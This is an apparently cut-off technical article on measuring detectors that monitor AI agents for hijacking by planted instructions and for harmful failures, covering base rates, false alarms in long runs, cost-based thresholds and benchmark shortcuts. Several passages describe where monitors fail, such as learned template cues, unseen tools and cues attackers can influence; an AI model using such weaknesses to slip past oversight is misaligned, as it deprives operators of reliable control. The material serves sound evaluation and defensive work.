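In computer security, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed attacks do. In the expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that flagged every intrusion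 record would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Several detectors of the time had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher.

Axelsson also considered how many false alarms operators would tolerate. No one had studied this for intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

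The absence of an alert is more reliable than an alert, but mostly because failures are rare. In the million-run example, a run without an alert has a 1 in 99,000 chance of being a critical failure, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the detector checks it.

### Precision of current agent detectors

Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of agent detectors. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the eleven evaluations tested how the results would change if attacks or anomalies were rarer.

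They then ran their own tests of several detectors of hijacked agents, using AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs. One detector was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features such as the tools the agent called and the length of the run. Its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77.1% of those in the test data and flagged 19.2% of the sound runs. If attackers had hijacked 2% of runs, 1,000 runs would produce 203 alerts, about 15 of them for real attacks, for a precision of 0.076.

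That figure also depends on which sound runs the test includes. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sound runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", sound runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the sound runs in the test. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if the test had no hard negatives and 0.039 if all its sound runs were hard negatives. An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should therefore expect more false alerts than a benchmark of routine tasks suggests.

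Detectors of ordinary failures have the same problem. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif test an activation-based detector on SILENT-Bench. At a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision is 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do, which implies a recall of about 63% in both cases. They conclude that such a monitor should be used to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

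Researchers often report precision without the false-positive rate, but readers can usually recover it. Advani reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91 for Trajectory Guard on 836 faulty and 1,000 sound plans. The calculation for rarer faults goes as follows:

1. The detector caught 0.91 × 836 = 761 faulty plans.
2. With a precision of 0.94, it must have raised 761 / 0.94 ≈ 810 alerts, so about 49 were false.
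3. Its false-positive rate was therefore 49 / 1,000 = 4.9%.
4. If 1% of 100,000 plans were faulty, it would raise 910 true alerts and 4,851 false ones, for a precision of 16%.
5. If 0.1% were faulty, it would raise 91 true alerts and 4,895 false ones, for a precision of 1.8%.

The next table applies the formula to several detectors. The results come from different test sets, so the table does not show which detector is best. The AlignmentCheck rows use AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that encounter planted instructions.

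| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million-run example | 90% | 1% | 65% | 48% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 4.9% | 27% | 16% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% | 19% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Recurrent network (AgentDrift) | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 13% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
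| Activation distance (SILENT-Bench) | 63% | 10% | 11% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 17.3% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Logistic regression (AgentDrift) | 77% | 19.2% | 8% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Even these figures may be optimistic. On AgentDrift, the Claude version of AlignmentCheck flagged 31.3% of sound runs instead of 3.8%, and its precision at a 2% attack rate fell from 32% to 5%.

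A perfect record on a small test is also weak evidence. One of the text classifiers that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 sound runs. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.4%, or up to 4,000 false alerts in the million-run example. The classifier had also learned features of the test data that real runs would not share, a problem the next section discusses.

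### False alarms in long runs

A detector that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags a sound step with probability f and its errors are independent, it flags at least one step in a sound run of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.1% and 50 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%. In the million-run example, that means about 48,800 sound runs flagged by mistake. Keeping the rate for whole runs at 0.009% would require a rate per step of about 0.00018%, or one false alarm in 555,000 steps.

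False alarms tend to cluster, because a run that looks odd at one step often looks odd at the next. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, 1,000 sound runs of 50 steps contain about 50 false flags. If these flags came in groups of five, they would affect only 10 runs. They can never affect more than 50 runs, so n × f is an upper limit on the share of sound runs with a false flag, whether or not the errors are independent.

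AlignmentCheck flags a run if it flags any action in that run. With Llama as the judge, it flagged 17.3% of sound AgentDojo runs. If its errors were independent, it would flag about 85% of sound runs ten times as long, because 0.827¹⁰ is about 0.15. A false-positive rate measured on short tasks therefore doesn't predict the rate for an agent that works for hours.

Checking more steps also gives the detector more chances to catch a real failure, but only if the failure leaves signs in several steps. A slow drift off the task may do so, but a wrong deletion may appear in a single call, and then the other 49 checks only add false alarms. If two of the 50 steps can delete data or move money, checking only those two lowers the false-positive rate from 4.9% to 0.2%.

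Operators who check every step can avoid this build-up by setting the threshold from the highest step score in each trusted run, as the SILENT-Bench detector does. The trusted runs need to be about as long as the live ones.

### When a second stage helps

A second detector can examine the runs the first one flags. Suppose each has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Together they have a recall of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. In the million-run example, this leaves 81 true alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of 45%, compared with 0.9% for one detector. The second detector examines 10,089 runs, which would cost about $5,100 if it cost $0.51 per run, like the GPT-4.1 state judge in the previous section.

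Multiplying the false-positive rates is correct only if the second detector is no more likely to flag a sound run that the first one flagged than any other sound run. This condition is often not met. For example, both detectors could flag the rebooking run from the first section. If the second stage cleared only half of the first stage's false alerts, about 5,000 would remain and precision would be 1.6%.

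The two versions of AlignmentCheck make overlapping errors. Abbasi and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.69 between them, whereas two judges with the same recall and false-positive rates but independent errors would have a kappa of only about 0.35 to 0.5, depending on the test set. The overlap is unsurprising, since both models received the same prompt and evidence.

Precision depends heavily on how much the judges' errors overlap. With alerts only on AgentDojo runs that both judges flagged, precision at a 2% attack rate would be 71% if their errors were independent. It would be about 30%, no better than using Claude alone, if Llama also flagged every sound run that Claude flagged. The true figure between these values cannot be determined from the kappa, which combines shared false alarms with shared misses.

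Giving the second judge different evidence should reduce the overlap in the judges' errors, but it may not. In the OS-Harm test by Setia and colleagues, the trace judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge raised 14, but these fell on 15 of the 86 harmless runs, so both judges flagged 5 of the same runs. Independent errors would have produced about one such run. Compared with using the trace judge alone, requiring both judges to agree would have removed one of six false alarms and lowered recall from 67% to 54%. The numbers are small, and some of the five runs may contain real harm that the annotators missed.

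### Choosing a threshold from costs

Low precision does not by itself make a detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for security teams: when attackers are rare, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The best threshold depends on what an alert costs and what it prevents. An operator can choose one in five steps:

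1. Sort the possible failures into severity classes and set a separate target for each.
2. For each class, estimate the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a timely review would prevent. If the review takes place after a payment has left, count only the part the company could still recover.
3. Estimate the cost of a review, including any delay to the customer.
4. Work out how many alerts the reviewers can handle.
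5. Lower each threshold as long as the additional alerts prevent more harm than they cost to review and the reviewers have time for them.

A review is worth its cost if the probability of a failure times the cost of a miss exceeds the cost of the review. The break-even probability is therefore

p = cost of a review / cost of a miss

Suppose the million runs contain 100 wrong account deletions that cost $20,000 each and 1,000 wrong refunds that cost $100 each. A review takes ten minutes and costs $5. A possible wrong deletion is worth reviewing if the probability of a failure is above 0.025% (1 in 4,000), while a possible wrong refund is worth reviewing only if the probability is above 5% (1 in 20).

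Suppose each class has its own detector with three possible thresholds. The high threshold gives 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the medium one gives 90% and 1%, and the low one gives 97% and 5%.

| Failure | Change in threshold | Additional alerts | Additional failures caught | Harm prevented per additional alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted account | No detector to high | 1,060 | 60 | $1,132 |
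| Deleted account | High to medium | 9,029 | 30 | $66 |
| Deleted account | Medium to low | 40,003 | 7 | $3.50 |
| Wrong refund | No detector to high | 1,599 | 600 | $38 |
| Wrong refund | High to medium | 9,291 | 300 | $3.23 |
| Wrong refund | Medium to low | 40,030 | 70 | $0.17 |

If each review costs $5, the operator should choose the medium threshold for deletions and the high one for refunds. The operator can accept much lower precision for deletions, the more serious class, than for refunds (0.9% compared with 38%) because catching one deletion saves enough money to pay for thousands of reviews.

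The calculation has to use only the additional alerts that a lower threshold raises, because the average over all alerts can make too low a threshold look worthwhile. At the low threshold, deletion alerts prevent an average of $39 of harm each, but nearly all of that comes from alerts that the medium threshold would also have raised. The 40,003 alerts that only the low threshold raises cost more than they save.

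The two chosen thresholds produce 11,688 alerts a year, which take about 1,950 hours to review, roughly one full-time job. Suppose the operator has only about half that time, enough for 5,700 alerts. Reviewers should start with the 1,060 strongest deletion alerts. The remaining 4,640 reviews should go to the next group of deletion alerts, which the table shows are worth $66 each, compared with $38 for refund alerts. The operator can select them by setting a threshold between high and medium or by reviewing a random half of the group. Either way, reviewers would catch about 75 of the 100 deletions. Refunds would need an automatic check.

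Rough estimates are often good enough for this purpose. If deletions were ten times rarer than assumed, lowering the threshold from high to medium would still prevent $6.70 of harm per additional alert, slightly more than a review costs.

The least certain assumption is that reviewers will recognize real failures. At the medium threshold, a reviewer would read about 40 deletion alerts per working day and find a real failure about every three days. If Axelsson is right about how operators respond to false alarms, many reviewers would start dismissing alerts without reading them carefully. An automatic second stage may therefore be worthwhile even when the costs alone would justify sending every alert to a person.

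### Which measure to use as a target

Accuracy is unsuitable for rare failures, since a detector that never raises an alert scores best in the million-run example.

F1 changes with prevalence. The detector in that example would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of failures and sound runs, but it has an F1 of 0.02 on the million runs. F1 also doesn't account for costs. For the deleted accounts, F1 is 0.10 at the high threshold and 0.02 at the medium one, so an operator who maximized F1 would choose the high threshold. That choice would save $45,000 in reviews and allow another $600,000 of harm.

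AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but it is a poor measure of precision. It weights every part of the ranking equally, while detecting rare failures precisely requires a threshold that very few sound runs exceed.

Prevalence-weighted average precision concentrates on the top of the ranking. The evaluator lowers the threshold in stages, calculates at each stage what precision would be at a chosen prevalence π, and averages the results:

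Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × precision(θₖ, π)

Here Rₖ is the recall at threshold θₖ. In the toy example from the first section, three failures scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and one of the four sound runs scored 0.7. At a prevalence of 2%, the precision is 1 at the first failure, 0.05 at the second and 0.08 at the third, so the average precision is 0.38. The AUROC of the same scores is 0.83. Random scores give an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence.

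The measures can rank the same detectors differently, as four of the results on AgentDrift show. These results use the thresholds that caught 80% of attacks in the training data.

| Detector | AUROC | Weighted average precision at 2% | Recall at its threshold | Precision at its threshold and 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behavior only | 0.830 | 0.152 | 80% | 0.054 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.089 | 77% | 0.083 |
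| Logistic regression on behavior and tools | 0.879 | 0.232 | 77% | 0.076 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.382 | 68% | 0.238 |

AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the first regression but a much lower average precision, because it gave too many sound runs its highest scores. At a threshold that catches most attacks, however, AlignmentCheck has higher precision than the regression. The regression is therefore the better choice for a team that can read only a few alerts, while AlignmentCheck is better for one that wants to catch three quarters of attacks.

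Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this ambiguity because it measures the detector at a threshold the operator would use. The operator's review capacity determines the rate. In the million-run example, reviewing 5,700 alerts a year allows a false-positive rate of about 0.56%, so the operator would set a target for recall at that rate. Some developers report recall at 1%, which would produce about 10,000 false alerts in this example. The operator should measure the false-positive rate on sound runs like its own, including difficult ones.

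Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, weighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, all with a stated prevalence and a description of the sound runs. They suggest prevalences from 1% to 10%. Their test sets were too small for lower values, but critical failures may be far rarer than 1%.

*PreAct-Bench* sets one of the few explicit accuracy targets for a monitor. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical runs and has a precision of at least 70% when 8% of runs are unethical. *PreAct-Bench* describes these limits as lenient, yet none of the models it tested met both. A monitor that just met them would have a false-positive rate of 2.8%. To keep the same precision when only 1 in 10,000 runs is unethical, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.003%.

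### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article gives no figure and does not mention monitors of agents. Providers must declare, in the instructions for use, the accuracy level and the measure they used, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. The requirement takes effect on December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

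Because the article leaves the choice of measure open, a provider could truthfully declare 99.99% accuracy for a monitor that never raises an alert, though a regulator might well reject that level as inappropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity as well.

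The NIST report by Rao and colleagues sets no target either. It collects the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Participants said the field has no trusted standards for monitoring, and that operators need baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. They also pointed to the cost of human reviewers and the shortage of reliable labels, which an operator needs to know about before setting a threshold.

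Industrial safety engineers have numerical targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as automatic shutdown valves, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that has to act only occasionally, the level depends on the probability that it fails when needed. A chart from the instrument maker PR electronics lists the probability range for each level. The last column gives the equivalent recall.

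| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Equivalent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to under 10% | Over 90%, up to 99% |
| 2 | 0.1% to under 1% | Over 99%, up to 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.01% to under 0.1% | Over 99.9%, up to 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.001% to under 0.01% | Over 99.99%, up to 99.999% |

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* defines the target, the permitted probability of failure, as the tolerable number of accidents per year divided by the number of times per year the safety function has to act. If the operator in the million-run example could tolerate one undetected deletion a year out of 100, the permitted probability would be 1%, and the detector would need 99% recall. The detector with 90% recall misses 10% of deletions, which puts it just outside the weakest safety integrity level.

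The comparison with agent monitors is loose. These ranges apply to functions that have to act about once a year or less. For functions that have to act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Engineers also calculate the probability partly from how often they test the equipment for hidden faults. Such a test can reveal a stuck valve, but if a language-model judge consistently overlooks a kind of failure, a test will reveal this only if it includes an example. The ranges also don't limit false alarms. A detector that flagged all million runs would satisfy level 4 because it would never miss a failure, so an agent monitor needs a separate limit on false alarms.

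## Testing a detector before it is relied on

A detector that meets its target on a benchmark can still miss it in use. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on AgentDrift's synthetic runs, and it separated hijacked runs from sound ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). On recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, it scored 0.520, little better than guessing. The checks below can expose such a problem early. The first two need little more than existing data, while most of the later ones require new runs or retraining.

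### The mix of failed and sound runs

Test sets with a large share of attacks, like those in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, make precision look better than it will be in use. The previous section's regression on behavior and tools has a precision of about 80% on AgentDrift, which has 831 hijacked runs and 825 sound ones, but 7.6% at a 2% attack rate.

A test set doesn't need a realistic proportion of failures, because the base-rate formula can convert its results to any prevalence. Discarding failures until they make up 2% of the test set wastes data. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, and the uncertainty interval around average precision was about 2.5 times as wide as when they kept every failure and weighted the results.

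The calculation assumes that live runs resemble the test runs within each class. Evaluators therefore need to say which runs they counted as sound, and whether these include runs in which an attack failed. AgentDrift has 1,500 runs in which the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it. The regression flagged 22% of those in the test set, compared with 12% of ordinary sound runs. These alerts are useful to an operator who wants to know about every attempted attack, but they are false alarms for one who is looking for harm. The choice can also change a result considerably. Adding 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to the sound runs from AgentDojo raised the AUROC of the regression trained on AgentDrift from 0.473 to 0.626.

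### Run length and word counts as baselines

A complicated detector is worth its cost only if it beats a trivial one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, compared detectors of failed runs with a baseline that uses only a run's size and the counts of its events. The CatchBench project page gives these AUROC values for 376 software-repair runs from the SWE-Gym collection and 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench:

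| Detector | SWE-Gym | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Run size and event counts | 0.663 | 0.619 |
| ECOD, a general-purpose outlier detector | 0.765 | 0.555 |
| DOMINANT, a general-purpose graph detector | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| GUARDIAN, designed for teams of agents (adapted) | 0.767 | 0.542 |
| G-Safeguard, designed for teams of agents and trained on labels (adapted) | 0.828 | 0.626 |
| Size, counts and the dependencies between steps | 0.804 | 0.665 |

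On τ-bench, three of the detectors did worse than the size baseline and G-Safeguard barely beat it.

The baseline has to be flexible enough to capture how the risk of failure varies with the number of steps. The size baseline in the table is linear, so it assumes that each additional step changes the odds of failure by the same factor. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a spline, a curve that allows the risk to rise over some lengths and fall over others. On SWE-Gym, adding information about dependencies between steps raised AUROC by 0.147 over the linear baseline, but changed it by −0.005 (interval −0.026 to 0.015) over the spline. On τ-bench, the gain was 0.046 over the linear baseline and 0.045 over the spline.

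Run length can also leak into a test of early warning. Zhao and colleagues scored detectors on the first 25% of each run, and on SWE-Gym a spline on size alone reached 0.794. But the length of the first quarter indicates the length of the whole run, which isn't available to a live monitor while the run is in progress. Testing after a fixed number of steps would avoid this leak.

Word counts are an equally useful baseline. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated the 12,536 runs in *AgentDrift* with one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it separate instructions and one worked example for each category of run, such as sound runs, successful attacks and hard negatives. To check for shortcuts, they trained a regression on six simple features, including run length and the number of suspicious keywords. It caught only 55% of the attacks, with an AUROC of 0.734, and they concluded that solving the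 benchmark requires modeling the sequence of steps.

The classifier with an AUROC of 0.999 contradicts that conclusion. It is a regression on the words and word pairs in a run and ignores the order of the steps. Each category had its own template, and the classifier learned the templates. For example, the token "2026" occurs in 74% of ordinary sound training runs but only 5% of hijacked ones. A rule that flagged every run without that token would catch 95% of the hijacked runs and also flag 26% of the ordinary sound ones. Removing all digits or all names changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, so many other words must carry the same information.

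Pinjari and Saint-Germain had found a different leak. Each run has a cast made up of a fictitious user, company and contacts, and most casts occur in only one category. Looking up the cast in the training data identified attacks with 86% accuracy, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Yet when Abbasi and colleagues used different casts for training and testing, none of their detectors got measurably worse. Fixing a known leak therefore does not show that a benchmark has no others.

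The templates also make results on AgentDrift hard to interpret. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.983 for its own neural detector, which was trained and tested on this collection. The detector may recognize hijacking, but the score cannot show this because word counts alone separate the classes almost perfectly. Similarly, five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised runs and in none of its sound runs, so a text search for them has an AUROC of 0.998.

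The order of a list can also provide a shortcut. One CatchBench task is to find tools that an agent has access to but does not need. In one of the task's six data sources, the needed tool always comes first. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest finds all 510 unneeded tools there without a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues noticed this because they scored each source separately.

Attackers can influence some of the cues detectors learn, so a detector that scores well on existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

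### Failures written by a model

Many developers test their detectors on failures written by a language model. Advani, who tested Trajectory Guard on failures written by GPT-5, concedes that relying on such failures "risks circularity". If GPT-5 never produces a certain kind of failure, the test cannot show whether the detector catches it. Advani's two outside collections contain no runs without failures, so they reduce this problem only for recall.

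Planted failures also differ in type from natural ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults in data pipelines with ten real incidents and finds no overlap in the types of fault. Almost all the real incidents were logic errors with no visible symptom, while the planted faults included structural ones, some of which produced explicit errors. The table shows how often each model's first guess at the root cause was correct.

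| Model | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which suggests that planted faults can help a team choose between designs, though three models and ten incidents are weak evidence. A model's percentage on planted faults does not predict its percentage on real incidents. Here, the two better models did better on the real incidents than on the planted faults.

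The act of planting a failure can leave a mark. Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for accepting planted faults as evidence:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No simple rule that looks for traces of the editing can find it.
3. Runs with and without planted faults are otherwise similar.
4. The labels do not depend on any detector's output.
5. People have confirmed that the fault is real.

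Their own data, 188 successful software-repair runs with planted faults, failed this test. They had planted the faults by changing the recorded links between steps, for example so that a step appeared to use an outdated version of a file. In the original records, each file operation links to the previous operation on the same file, and every edit broke that pattern. A rule that checked for broken links found the planted step in all 188 runs and flagged none of the originals. A second version edits values in τ-bench runs instead and leaves no broken links, but nobody has yet confirmed that its faults are realistic.

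A model is also a poor judge of whether such data is labeled correctly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that had generated AgentDrift to review its own runs. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because their content looked suspicious, as it was meant to. People then read 1,200 runs and found 99.6% of them correctly labeled. Earlier, during development, human readers had found that fewer than one in ten attacks generated with a first draft of the instructions had correct labels.

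Simulated components can mislead in the same way as simulated failures. Dubey estimated the performance of a two-stage design by assuming that its second-stage judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound runs. A real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. With the measured rates, the design retained 43% of the detections achieved by consulting the judge at every step, down from 82% with the assumed rates.

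A team may have no natural examples of critical failures and have to rely on planted ones. It can reduce the differences in style between planted failures and sound runs by having the model that wrote the failures also rewrite sound runs without adding an error. A detector that flags these rewritten runs is reacting to the model's writing. Using one model to write the training failures and another to write the test failures also gives some protection against circularity. Any natural failures the team has are most valuable in the final test.

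### Tasks and tools absent from training

Scores tend to be too high when a developer tests a detector on the runs used to design it. After reading the failures in one set of runs, Dubey wrote the check that recalculates an agent's totals, and it caught 60% of those failures. The unchanged check caught 54% of the failures in 120 later runs.

The drop can be much larger if a detector has memorized its training tasks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) studied attacks on agents performing 80 tasks. When the runs were split at random, most tasks appeared in both the training and test sets, and a detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments had an AUROC of 0.898. When no task appeared in both sets, its AUROC fell to 0.640. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector had partly learned which tasks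 the attacks came from. The AUROC of a detector that used the content of the calls fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

Separating tasks does not remove every shortcut. All of the attacks in that collection target one agent model, while eight models produced the sound runs, so a detector could score well by recognizing the model instead of the attack.

Nor is an unfamiliar task always a hard test. On AgentDrift, a regression on tool counts scored 0.777 with the standard split and 0.788 on unseen tasks, because all the tasks in a domain, such as banking, share the same tools. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool known from training:

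κ = test calls to tools that occur in the sound training runs / all test calls

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a week and its operator replaces the payment system. If 3,000 of the calls now go to new tools, coverage has dropped from 100% to 70%.

To isolate the effect of coverage, Abbasi and colleagues replaced a growing share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test set with an "unknown" marker. They changed nothing else about the runs and kept the thresholds fixed.

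| Detector | AUROC at 100% coverage | AUROC at 0% | False-positive rate at 100% | False-positive rate at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behavior only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Regression on behavior and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Recurrent network with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The ranking of the first three detectors reverses as coverage falls. The two regressions are about equal at 48% coverage, and the recurrent network falls behind the regression on behavior and tools between 78% and 48%. A team that chose the network for its benchmark score could therefore have the worst of the three once about half of its agent's calls go to new tools. At zero coverage and a 2% attack rate, the network's precision could not exceed 2.7% even if it caught every attack.

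The reversal happens because the detectors receive inputs that were absent from their training data. The recurrent network represents each tool by a list of 32 learned numbers and reserves one more list for unknown tools. No training run contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned suitable values for that list. Holding out a whole domain with all its tools had the same effect on the network's output for sound runs as multiplying the odds of an attack by about 680.

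The regression fails in a simpler way. Its score, on a logarithmic scale, is a sum of two parts:

score = behavioral part + tool part

If a run uses only unknown tools, its tool counts are all zero, so the tool part is the same constant for every such run. That constant multiplied the odds of an attack by 5 to 7, which explains the extra false alarms. It cannot change how these runs rank against each other, so their ranking depends entirely on the behavioral part. The behavioral weights were fitted to complement the tool counts, and without those counts they work less well than weights fitted to behavior alone.

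The remedy is dropout, hiding some inputs at random during training. The researchers replaced a fifth of the tool names in the network's training runs with the marker for unknown tools. The network learned to handle the marker, and its score on familiar tools did not drop. For the regression, they added a copy of the training data with the tool counts set to zero. It then scored almost as well in the held-out domains as the regression trained on behavior alone.

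The exact crossing point may not apply elsewhere. AgentDrift's five domains share no tools, and in AgentDojo, with one group of tasks held out at a time, the regression on behavior and tools did not consistently perform worse than the simpler one.

### Runs from another source

Testing a detector on runs from a different source is stricter than testing it on a held-out domain from the same benchmark, which has the same author as the training domains. The word-count classifier scored at least 0.980 on every domain held out from AgentDrift because all the domains used the same templates. Six of the eleven audited evaluations had no test on runs from a different source, and the other five had only a partial one.

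Pooling data from several sources can make a detector look more accurate than it is. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier can often label a prompt correctly by recognizing its dataset. In the usual test, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the usual test overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points, and standard remedies such as reweighting the training samples did not close the gap. An operator who pools data from several agents can reduce this risk by collecting both failed and sound runs from each agent.

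Abbasi and colleagues ran the corresponding test for hijacked agents. They used 2,294 compromised runs and 392 sound ones from AgentDojo, recorded from five commercial models. Only 7.5% of the tool calls in these runs were to tools that also appear in AgentDrift. As a control, shown in the last column of the table, they trained the same type of detector on AgentDojo and tested it on other AgentDojo tasks.

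| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on behavior only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Regression on behavior and tools | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings, after *DriftNet* | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The control shows that a detector with the same design can find attacks in AgentDojo when trained on it, so the failure can't be explained simply by AgentDojo being too hard. However, the word-count detector's score of 0.996 mostly reflects the five fixed phrases.

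AlignmentCheck, Meta's judge of individual actions, needed no training on either benchmark and reached 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It does not see the tools' outputs, so it cannot use the templates or the five phrases in those outputs. It also flagged fewer of the attacks that failed, 21% with Llama and 6% with Claude, compared with 31% for the word-count classifier trained on AgentDojo. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

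The Llama version's alerts were still not usable, despite its good ranking. As the previous section showed, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only about 10%.

The study trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, but did not try the reverse. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijacked run, so the study cannot identify which difference made the detectors fail. The result still gives operators a strong reason to test detectors on their own runs, which may differ from a benchmark in all of these ways.

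### Thresholds after a change

After a change, a detector can still rank runs well even though its threshold no longer works. The step-embedding detector shows this most clearly. It embeds the text of each step, so an unfamiliar tool name doesn't give it an untrained input. In domains held out from AgentDrift, its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the domains, and its recall fell to 34% and 62% in the other two. At a 2% attack rate, a false-positive rate of 10.6% limits precision to 16%, whereas the original rate allows more than 90%.

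The direction of the error is hard to predict. The regression on behavior and tools raised too many alerts in every held-out domain. The recurrent network's threshold also failed in every domain, but whether it raised too many alerts or too few varied with the random starting point used in training. Only the regression on behavior alone kept a working threshold in four of the five domains, and its false-positive rate was high to begin with.

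Even a judge that needs no training can have this problem. On AgentDojo, the Llama version of AlignmentCheck had 7.5 points higher recall with a threshold chosen on AgentDrift than with one chosen on AgentDojo itself, but its false-positive rate was also 6.4 points higher. If 2% of runs contain attacks, the AgentDrift threshold would catch 1.5 more attacks per 1,000 runs and raise about 63 more false alerts.

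An operator can partly correct a threshold without labels, usually by scoring recent runs and choosing the threshold that flags the same share of runs as before. With 200 runs and a target of 6%, the threshold is the twelfth-highest score. The true alert rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, so the operator should check the rate again as more runs arrive.

This method controls how many runs the detector flags, but it cannot improve which runs it flags. Abbasi and colleagues tried it with 200 unlabeled runs from each held-out domain. It lowered the average false-positive rate of the regression on behavior and tools from 50–72% to 22–31%. With the same method, the recurrent network's recall at a 2% attack rate was only 12–27%, compared with 68% on familiar domains. On the held-out domains, the network ranked many sound runs above the attacks, and those runs used up the permitted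 alerts.

Matching the old alert rate can also hide a real increase in failures. If an update to the agent doubles its failure rate, some of the additional alerts are correct, and raising the threshold would suppress them. Before recalibrating, someone should read a sample of the new alerts.

### A checklist and its costs

Abbasi and colleagues conclude with seven recommendations for evaluating detectors of hijacked agents. The recommendations apply equally to ordinary failures if the evaluator replaces attack patterns with classes of failure. The cost estimates are rough and assume that the team already has labeled test runs.

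| | What to do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report AUROC, prevalence-weighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated prevalences and with uncertainty intervals | Under a day of calculation. Low false-positive rates require thousands of sound runs. |
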